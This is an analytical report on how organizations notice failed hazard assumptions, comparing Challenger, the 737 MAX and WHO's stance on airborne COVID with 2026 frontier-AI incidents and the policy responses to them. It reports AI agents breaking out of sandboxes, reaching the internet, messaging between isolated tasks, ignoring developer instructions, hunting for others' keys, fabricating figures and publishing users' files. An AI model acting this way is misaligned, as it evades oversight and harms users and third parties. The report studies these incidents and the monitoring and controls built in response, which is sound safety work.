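Of the American measures, only the September accord directly addresses what went wrong in July. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to make sure that the models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this wording to incidents disclosed by three of the signatories, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, which by then had reported four cases. The signatories added the hazard to their joint commitments less than three months after the attack, which is faster than any legislature is likely to act.

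The accord is voluntary and has no trigger. It doesn't require a company to pause after any test result or to tell the government about any event. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies now have some deadlines. They will hire outside auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January.

The auditors are to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". OpenAI's monitors could have passed that test in July, because the company had never intended them to cover the cybersecurity evaluations. An auditor who follows this wording literally will check how well a company carries out its plan, and may approve a plan written for the wrong hazard. The January standards could prevent this by specifying which work the controls must cover.

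### Who can change the triggers

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The first recommendations are due 15 months after the governor signed the law on 29 September 2025. At a sixfold yearly gain, the computing power needed for a given ability will fall more than ninefold in that time.

The review is also narrow. The California Legislature asked for recommendations on three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It did not ask about "deploy" or "critical safety incident". Even if the department does everything required of it and the legislature accepts all its advice, an attack like July's might be no easier to report. New York's new office can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act, but its first report is not due until January 2028.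 The act also provides for rulemaking, though the 10²⁶ figure is in the statute itself.

The European Commission has more freedom, because it can change the 10²⁵ figure through secondary legislation and can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. That suits a hazard that changes every few months. American legislators had a reason to keep the decision for themselves, since an official who can lower a threshold at will can bring almost any company under the law. But they could have kept that control and still asked for a wider review.

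### Emergency plans

None of these instruments is an emergency plan. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review them and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law gives the office no power to stop a training run or take a model out of use, and it does not specify what the police should do about software in a data centre.

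The June order does include preparations that would help against any attacker, human or not. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. The enforcement section is narrower. It tells the attorney general to prosecute "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", but no person directed the July attack. The White House has also set up a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), but that report would at most be a step towards a plan.

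Some published government emergency documents mention AI. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. China's national emergency response plan, revised the same year, lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks, as Brian Tse of the consultancy Concordia AI wrote in *Time*. Britain's 2023 *National Risk Register* classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem, but its detailed scenarios are for acute risks, or sudden events like the influenza pandemic that British planners prepared for.

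A plan for a sudden AI emergency would need a trigger that officials could recognise at the time. The cause of a flood or an epidemic is usually fairly clear, but Hugging Face at first saw only a break-in by an unknown attacker. Emergency officials facing a dangerous AI system may likewise see only a cyberattack, a power cut or an unexplained illness at first. If their plan starts only when somebody has shown that an AI system is responsible, it may start after most of the damage is done.

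## How organizations notice, and why warnings fail to register

Most people who come across signs of a faulty hazard model see only a local problem, such as a sticking valve, a result that looks too high or a colleague who keeps objecting. For the plan to change, someone has to recognise that the problem contradicts one of its assumptions, and then persuade a person who can change it.

| What people notice | Example | What must happen before a decision |
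|---|---|---|
| A precursor, meaning an earlier and milder event with the same cause | The valve that stuck open at Davis-Besse | Someone works out what the event would do in worse conditions and tells everyone with the same equipment |
| A measurement outside the planned range | TEPCO's calculation of a 15.7-metre wave | Someone sets a date for deciding whether the measurement or the plan is wrong, and adds protection until then |
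| A weakness in an exercise | The 12 actions from Exercise Alice | A named person takes on each action, with the time and money to finish it |
| An outsider's criticism | METR's objections to Anthropic's staff survey | The outsider sees enough to judge, and the organization has to answer |
| Dissent from staff | The Babcock & Wilcox engineer's memo | The objection reaches someone with authority, in a form that person accepts |
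| An improvised departure from the plan | A Lion Air crew who switched off a motor to keep control of their aircraft | The crew report what they did and why the plan did not fit |

Improvised departures are especially easy to lose because they often work. The job gets done, nobody complains, and the plan stays as it was.

### Unnoticed warnings and accepted ones

In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner asked why organizations so often had the facts they needed before a disaster but failed to use them. He compared official inquiries into three British disasters in a 1976 paper, *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, and extended the work to 84 accident reports in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978).

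Turner's sequence begins with people who share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions based on them. During what he called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people miss or misread them. Then something happens that nobody can misread, and after the rescue, people revise their beliefs.

One of his cases was Aberfan, a Welsh mining village where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and houses in October 1966, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Waste heaps there had slipped before. The local council had complained to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school, but the board gave outsiders' complaints little weight. The villagers worried mainly about the tipping of very wet waste, and once they believed this had stopped, they thought the danger had gone. Turner called such a problem a decoy. It is well defined, and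 people's success in dealing with it draws attention away from a vaguer and worse one. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was another decoy.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had noticed damage to the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets years earlier. The designers had expected that hot gas would never damage the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol measured the damage, calculated that a ring could lose far more material and still seal, and recorded the risk as acceptable. They then treated similar damage on later flights as normal. When the damage went beyond what they had seen before, they analysed it again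 and accepted the wider range.

Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had started out suspecting that they knowingly broke them to stay on schedule. On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (about 12°C). That was the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, after which they had found serious damage. NASA's managers wanted data linking cold to damage. The engineers could not supply convincing data, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

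The two accounts suggest different remedies. If warnings are scattered among people who don't talk to each other, an organization needs someone to collect them. That would have done little for NASA, where the engineers had filed and discussed the evidence for years. Someone there needed to ask why the original assumption of no damage at all had failed, instead of asking whether the latest damage was worse than the last.

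Turner and Vaughan both chose cases that ended badly, which is a serious limitation. Organizations that never have a disaster also have odd results and ignored memos in their files, and neither of them counted those. Finding a warning in the archive therefore does not show that a sensible person would have picked it out at the time. Vaughan recognizes this and stresses how often flights with no damage followed one with a damaged joint.

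### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was close to stalling. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor failed, it could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing accepted this because it assumed pilots would recognise the movement and counter it within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew for a runaway motor in the tail. Boeing therefore saw no need to train them on MCAS.

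Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption about response time. In 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft.

On 28 October 2018, a sensor failed on a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta, and the crew struggled to control the plane as its nose kept dropping. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the tail motor and landed safely. Their written report listed several faults but didn't mention that they had switched off the motor. The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft, and it crashed into the sea with 189 people on board.

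The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on 7 November telling pilots to use the existing procedure. FAA analysts completed a risk assessment on 3 December and, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life if nobody corrected the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

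Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reported that the agency defended itself by saying it had used the assessment to validate its decision to issue the directive. The arithmetic gives this some support. If the MAX flew for 45 years, 15 accidents would mean an average of one every three years. The chance of at least one in the 14 weeks after the assessment would then be about 8%, and lower in practice because airlines had received only a small part of the planned fleet. Regulators often allow an aircraft to fly for a limited time with a known fault. Still, Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said the FAA had "rolled the dice", and an 8% chance of losing a full airliner is very high by aviation standards.

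A worse problem with the estimate was that the analysts assumed 99 crews out of 100 could follow the directive and react within ten seconds, amid many alarms. The directive worked only if pilots behaved as expected, and the FAA relied on much the same expectation to judge whether the directive was good enough. If one crew in ten failed instead of one in 100, the same calculation would give about 150 accidents.

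Two airline crews were known to have met the fault by then. One crashed, and the other had a third pilot to help. If only one crew in 100 fails to handle the fault, the chance that at least one of the first two does is about 2%. Neither crew had seen the directive, and nobody would have done this calculation without a crash, but the result was still a good reason to test ordinary crews in a simulator, with the directive in hand, before relying on them.

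On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The crew switched off the motor, as the directive required, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after a second risk assessment. Several other countries had already done so. DeFazio later called the assumption about pilots "tragically wrong", as quoted in HMG Aerospace's *MCAS failure could have caused 15 more MAX crashes*.

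According to AVweb, the committee blamed "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers", a lack of openness by Boeing's managers, and weak oversight. One of its investigators told CBS News it was striking that a demonstrably unsafe aircraft had complied with the regulations. A later National Academy of Sciences review made 13 recommendations. The weaknesses it found in the FAA's method included insufficient training and expertise, according to *Flying* magazine's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*.

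### How COVID-19 spreads through the air

The World Health Organization (WHO) faced a mismatch of another sort in 2020, over the size of the particles that carry the virus. In still air, a small drop of density ρ and diameter d falls at a speed of roughly

v = ρ × g × d² / (18 × μ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the viscosity of air. A drop 100 micrometres wide falls 1.5 metres in about five seconds. One that is 5 micrometres wide takes about half an hour, long enough for air currents to carry it across a room.

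If large drops spread a disease, people can protect themselves by staying a metre or two apart and washing their hands. Small drops make a room with stale air dangerous even at a distance, so ventilation and close-fitting masks matter much more. Infection-control specialists had long set the boundary between large and small at 5 micrometres and treated anything larger as falling quickly to the ground. But by the formula, a drop of 10 or even 20 micrometres stays up for minutes. Katherine Randall and colleagues argued in 2021 that the 5-micrometre figure came from tuberculosis research, where it described which particles reach deep into the lungs, and that later writers mistook it for the size at which particles float.

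| Date | WHO's position |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | COVID-19 "is NOT airborne" |
| 9 July 2020 | Nobody can rule out short-range spread by aerosols (fine floating particles) in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms |
| 30 April 2021 | People can catch the virus by inhaling it, mainly at close range |
| 23 December 2021 | The virus can also spread over longer distances, which WHO now calls "airborne" |
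| April 2024 | New terms for all such diseases, without the 5-micrometre line |

Evidence for airborne transmission of COVID-19 was available early. In January 2020, ten people from three families fell ill after eating at neighbouring tables in a badly ventilated restaurant in Guangzhou. On 10 March, 61 members of a choir in Washington state rehearsed together. One had symptoms, 52 others became confirmed or probable cases, and two died. In early April, 36 scientists led by the physicist Lidia Morawska appealed to WHO. In July, Morawska and Donald Milton published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, supported by 239 scientists.

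WHO's advisers had reasons for doubt. Most known infections were among close contacts. Each case infected two or three others on average, while a measles patient can infect a dozen or more. Laboratories struggled to grow live virus from air samples, and hospitals were short of the respirators that staff would need against an airborne disease.

Some of this evidence was weaker than it looked. Floating particles, like cigarette smoke, are thickest near the person who breathes them out, so infections among close contacts are consistent with both airborne and large-drop transmission. Contact tracers who list only people who came within a metre or two will rarely find anyone infected across a room. Slow spread doesn't rule out airborne transmission either, since tuberculosis is airborne and spreads slowly. WHO was also demanding direct proof of airborne transmission, although there was no comparable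 proof for large drops. Thiokol's engineers faced the same uneven standard the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that launching was dangerous but nobody had to prove that it was safe.

WHO changed its advice sooner than its wording. It published guidance on ventilating buildings in March 2021, nine months before it used the word "airborne". Even so, Soumya Swaminathan, its departing chief scientist, told the journal *Science* in November 2022 that WHO should have acknowledged the airborne route much earlier. It is hard to estimate how many infections that would have prevented, because governments made their own decisions about schools, masks and offices.

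### How much evidence is enough

The reasoning that lets a developer apply safeguards while still in doubt also applies to revising a plan. Suppose planners put the chance that their hazard model is wrong at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. They then observe something ten times likelier if the model is wrong than if it is right. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten:

(1/19) × 10 = 10/19, a probability of 10/29, or about 34%

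A second, independent observation of the same strength raises the odds to 100 to 19, or about 84%.

Whether to act depends on the cost of each mistake. Let missing a real mismatch cost ten times as much as a needless revision, and let p be the probability that the model is wrong. Revising is the better choice when

p × 10 > (1 − p) × 1, or p > 1/11, about 9%

The first observation is therefore enough, even though about two times in three it turns out to be a false alarm.

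The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate. Planners who began at 0.1% would reach only 1% after the first observation and 9% after the second, so they would barely be ready to act when colleagues who began at 5% were almost convinced. Organizations rarely have a good basis for choosing between the two estimates, and a long period without accidents may have made the lower one feel natural.

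It is also easy to overestimate how independent two observations are. If the second comes from the same faulty sensor, or from an analyst who has read the first report, it may add almost no evidence. The factor of ten is also a judgement, usually made by people who believe in the old model. Specialists at WHO counted infections among close contacts as evidence that the virus spread in large droplets, when the true factor was nearer to one, meaning that those infections did little to favor either explanation.

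Organizations can also make the opposite error by looking only at the alarming results. If they run 50 independent checks, each with a 2% chance of an odd result when the model is right and a 20% chance when it is wrong, a correct model will still produce at least one odd result about 64% of the time. Only one odd result among the 50 is strong evidence *for* the model, because a wrong model would produce about ten on average. But the 49 ordinary results support the model only if those checks could have detected the error, and many checks are not able to.

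A plan can be wrong in many ways, so knowing that it is wrong isn't enough to decide what to do next. Past the 9% line, a temporary safeguard and a quick test may be a more sensible first step than a new plan.

### Outside assessors with inside access

Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished AI model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, was seeking the role of embedded evaluator for itself, but the events of July 2026 support its case.

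On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own understanding. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face about a similar role.

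Anthropic could redact METR's November assessment of its research, but METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Readers can therefore tell how much evidence they haven't seen, but they have to rely on METR's account of what it shows.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four evaluators. Their published terms differ considerably.

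Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would detect it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

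METR may set its own priorities, but at first only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. The research group will have six weeks, starting in early December, and says its access will not be comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about such models. The research prototype that did most of the damage in July was internal-only, so under these terms Transluce could have reported its findings about that model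 to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but not to the public.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with employees matter because "They help you find your blind spots." If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

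Von Arx's objection is the strongest when the goal is to find a wrong hazard model. An assessor with a fixed scope can discover that a safeguard works badly, but OpenAI chose the scope from risks it already recognises, so the assessor is less likely to find one it has missed. In May 2026 one internal team knew about the agents' messages, but the leaders who later needed that knowledge did not. An outsider could have made the connection only by hearing about the messages, perhaps by chance. OpenAI has reasons to limit casual access, including trade secrets and staff privacy, and a narrow assessment by skilled people is still much better than none.

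### Deadlines for disclosing incidents

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed a new procedure for reporting incidents and six further cases, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. An unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Another model had searched public code for other people's access keys, then invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. Models had also put users' files on public websites without asking.

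Under the procedure, any employee may flag a suspected case. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation go on a slower track. An employee overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leaders.

These incidents are useful precursors because nobody suffered great harm and other companies can check for the same behaviour. By contrast, Babcock & Wilcox never told its customers about most of its stuck valves. The procedure's slower track, however, is generally for complex cases involving third parties, and the attack on Hugging Face was such a case. The procedure is also voluntary, and a deadline cannot start until someone flags a case. The public heard about the earliest of the six incidents, from October 2025, about eleven months after it happened.

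Publishing an incident doesn't ensure that anyone asks which assumption it contradicts. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this, but nobody disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle biological and hacking risks. This arrangement puts the analysis closer to the engineers, who may take it more seriously than a memo from a central office. It also makes each team more likely to treat a strange event as its own small problem. OpenAI says these senior staff all report to its head of safety, who would have to connect events across teams.

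### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff are often the first to see a mismatch, and at OpenAI some apparently did. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the letter, which takes this account from The New York Times. If the account is right, the monitoring gap was less of an oversight than OpenAI's own reports suggest, because executives had been warned about it and had judged it acceptable.

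On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its investigation found they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not say what information was involved. Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

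The three replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the company's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking to the press and say they do not believe they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders.

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, while the company was still writing the rules for such work.
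- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that senior leaders knew of this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the people who wrote the letter have an obvious interest in defending themselves. OpenAI may be withholding evidence because publishing it would reveal what the company wants to protect. A company whose models can attack computer systems has good reason to control what information is shared outside it, and self-deleting messages make it hard to check what someone shared. Both accounts could also be largely true, since the researchers may have followed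 their teams' working habits and still broken a written rule.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. Someone deciding whether to raise a concern with an outside assessor now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over outside contacts, but doesn't know which contacts are allowed. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with external safety organizations. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access. The terms announced in November are narrower than Altman's promise, but nothing published shows that the dismissals were the reason.

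## What has allowed fast revision, and when revision weakens a plan

Organizations differ widely in how quickly they act once a planning assumption has failed. In April 2010 Britain's aviation regulator replaced a rule about volcanic ash in five days, but British ministers kept their influenza strategy for more than nine years after Exercise Cygnus. A quick change isn't always an improvement, and people who want to be rid of an expensive rule can quickly find reasons to drop it.

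### Volcanic ash, April 2010

Volcanic ash melts in the heat of a jet engine and hardens into glass on the parts behind the combustion chamber. Ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over Indonesia in 1982 and of a KLM 747 over Alaska in 1989. Both crews restarted their engines and landed. International guidance told pilots to avoid ash, whatever its concentration. Engine makers had not agreed on a safe level, and there was little need for one as long as pilots could fly around the plume.

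That assumption failed after 14 April 2010, when the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began an explosive eruption and the wind carried its ash over some of the busiest airspace in the world. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, forecast the ash's path with a computer model that could predict ash far too thin for a pilot to see. A ban on flying through any ash therefore closed much of Europe's airspace, including Britain's on 15 April. Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights, and their trade association estimated the lost revenue at $1.7 billion.

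Nobody had all the information needed for a better rule. The Met Office had the forecasts, the manufacturers knew most about how much ash their engines could tolerate, and the airlines could send up test flights. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's regulator, brought these groups together. It could also set the rule, because national regulators could depart from the international guidance. On 20 April the manufacturers accepted a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air, and the airspace reopened that evening. Between 0.2 and 2 milligrams, airlines had to assess the risk themselves, inspect each aircraft for ash damage before and after every flight, and report any problems. In May the CAA also allowed short periods of flight in up to 4 milligrams if the manufacturers agreed.

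Airline executives complained that the closure relied on a theoretical model. Other critics doubted the new limit because there was little evidence about thin ash. In 2000, a NASA research aircraft had flown through a faint ash cloud for about seven minutes. The crew noticed nothing wrong with the engines, but mechanics later found damage inside all four.

A limit on concentration also doesn't account for how long an engine is exposed. If the core of an engine takes in 100 cubic metres of air per second, then at 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre it takes in 0.2 grams of ash per second, or 720 grams in an hour. It would take in the same amount in two hours at the limit as in one hour at twice the limit. Rolls-Royce engineers who re-examined the evidence some years later argued for counting exposure time as well as concentration. The forecasts were also rough. If a forecast is wrong by a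 factor of ten in either direction, air marked as 2 milligrams per cubic metre may contain anything from 0.2 to 20.

No airliner crashed because of the new limit, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even 100,000 flights through thin ash without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that the crash risk was below about 3 in 100,000 per flight, a ceiling many times higher than the normal risk of flying. The inspections probably provided better evidence, since they could reveal damage long before an engine failed.

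### South Korea's test approvals

In 2015 South Korea had 186 cases of MERS and 38 deaths. The first patient visited several hospitals before anyone diagnosed him, and much of the spread happened in hospitals. Afterwards the government created an emergency route for diagnostic tests. When the disease control agency asks, the drug safety ministry can let companies temporarily make and sell a test without the usual licence, which takes many months to get.

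On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known COVID-19 cases, officials called representatives of more than 20 companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. They asked for a test immediately and promised quick approval. Kogene Biotech was the first company to receive approval, eight days later on 4 February. When a large outbreak began in Daegu two weeks after that, private laboratories were already testing. Reuters reported in March that officials had accepted a risk by vetting the tests quickly and spot-checking them later.

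An emergency route doesn't produce this result by itself. The United States had one too, and its regulator approved a test on the same day as South Korea. But that test came from a single government agency, and many of the kits it sent to state laboratories had a faulty component. Other laboratories needed emergency approval to use tests they had developed, until the regulator relaxed this rule on 29 February. South Korean officials had asked many companies for tests at once, so a faulty batch from one company could not stop testing. By mid-March South Korea had tested about 290,000 people, while the United States, with more than six times the population, had run about 60,000 tests.

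### OpenAI after July 2026

OpenAI stopped work before it wrote the new requirements. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly soon, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two-week pause in reinforcement learning was the first time the company had stopped parts of its development over safety. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments.

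The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also cited Astra's growing abilities. But the break-in had exposed a false assumption. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

In the wider monitoring, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model writes in, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could keep going for about an hour even if everyone follows the procedure.

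OpenAI has since shortened part of that delay. It now trains models offline, stops work automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. An automatic stop is useful for a boundary that no model has any reason to cross, but staff still have to judge behaviour that could be innocent.

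Constantin describes the 20% extra computing needed for monitoring as a fifth of the machine. That is too high if it means all of OpenAI's computing, because the 20% applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. If monitored work made up 30% of the total, monitoring would add 6% to OpenAI's computing. The delays may have been a bigger burden than the monitoring itself, since a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting for the stricter controls in mid-August.

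OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, lists OpenAI's findings, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. These are close to what the agents had done in July, which suggests that OpenAI was now testing for the right hazard, but also that the first repairs, though quick, had not been enough.

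The written framework has changed much more slowly. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it needed an approach that went beyond the Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later it used that same framework to conclude that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described OpenAI's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI had apparently not published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December.

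OpenAI has good reasons to take time over rewriting its framework, since it is still learning which controls work and has promised to involve outside organizations. But California's law holds a company to its published framework, so a practice that OpenAI has described only in a blog post is easier to drop. Also, under the old framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group can only recommend safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, with a board committee overseeing them. That arrangement let the company stop work quickly in August and would let it resume just as quickly.

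### What the quick revisions had in common

| Revision | When the evidence arrived | When the change came | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| British ash limit | 15 April 2010, when the airspace closed | 20 April 2010 | 5 days |
| South Korea's first approved test | 27 January 2020, at the meeting with test makers | 4 February 2020 | 8 days |
| OpenAI's controls on Astra | Early August 2026, in test results | 7 August 2026 | A few days |
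| OpenAI's written framework | 20 July 2026, when staff linked their agents to the break-in | Apparently unfinished in early December | More than 4 months |
| WHO's use of the word "airborne" | Early April 2020, in the scientists' appeal | 23 December 2021 | More than 20 months |
| Britain's pandemic strategy | October 2016, in Exercise Cygnus | March 2026 | More than 9 years |

These times depend on when the count starts. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw its agents exchange messages and reach the internet, about eight weeks before the company began to change its controls. South Korea took eight days in 2020 because it had spent part of the previous five years preparing the legal route.

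In the three fastest cases, the people who could decide were in direct contact with the people who had the data. The CAA could call the engine makers, South Korean officials could promise approval to the companies in the room, and OpenAI's leaders controlled the computers they wanted to stop. After Cygnus, by contrast, a subcommittee of ministers asked the right questions but never met again.

These decisions also didn't have to be final. The CAA changed its limit again within a month, South Korea's approvals were temporary, and OpenAI could restart one kind of work at a time. WHO was trying to settle what kind of disease COVID-19 was, which is a much harder question to answer provisionally.

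Existing rules also helped. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, so its staff did not have to argue for them in August. The CAA had no limit ready, and its hurried choice of one is the weakest part of the ash decision.

Financial losses added to the pressure for fast revision in 2010. Airlines lost large sums every day the airspace was closed, and they complained loudly. Nobody lost money while Britain had the wrong pandemic strategy or while OpenAI left some evaluations unmonitored. Organizations are therefore likely to correct a rule that is too strict much faster than one that is too lax, even when the lax rule is more dangerous.

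These few cases were chosen because they were fast, so they can't show that the same conditions would lead to fast revision elsewhere. A fast decision can also be unsound. The FAA issued its 737 MAX directive nine days after the Lion Air crash, but the directive relied on the same assumption about pilots that the crash had called into question.

### Anthropic's five versions

Anthropic published five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in less than five months of 2026, about five weeks apart on average.

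| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Ended the implied commitment to pause alone; added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research; confirmed that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in choosing Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
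| 3.3 | 26 May | Changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrowed the research threshold; required Anthropic to disclose redactions; limited who must receive fully unredacted reports |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out a short procedure for changing the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect. Outsiders can therefore check each change, which they can't do when a company changes its practices informally.

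Several of these revisions corrected wording that people had found ambiguous or hard to apply, such as a threshold's definition of faster AI progress, which Anthropic clarified in April. In July it decided that this threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other sources of progress dwindled, leaving the overall pace unchanged. That is consistent with the aim of detecting a runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could take over much of the research while the company stays below the threshold.

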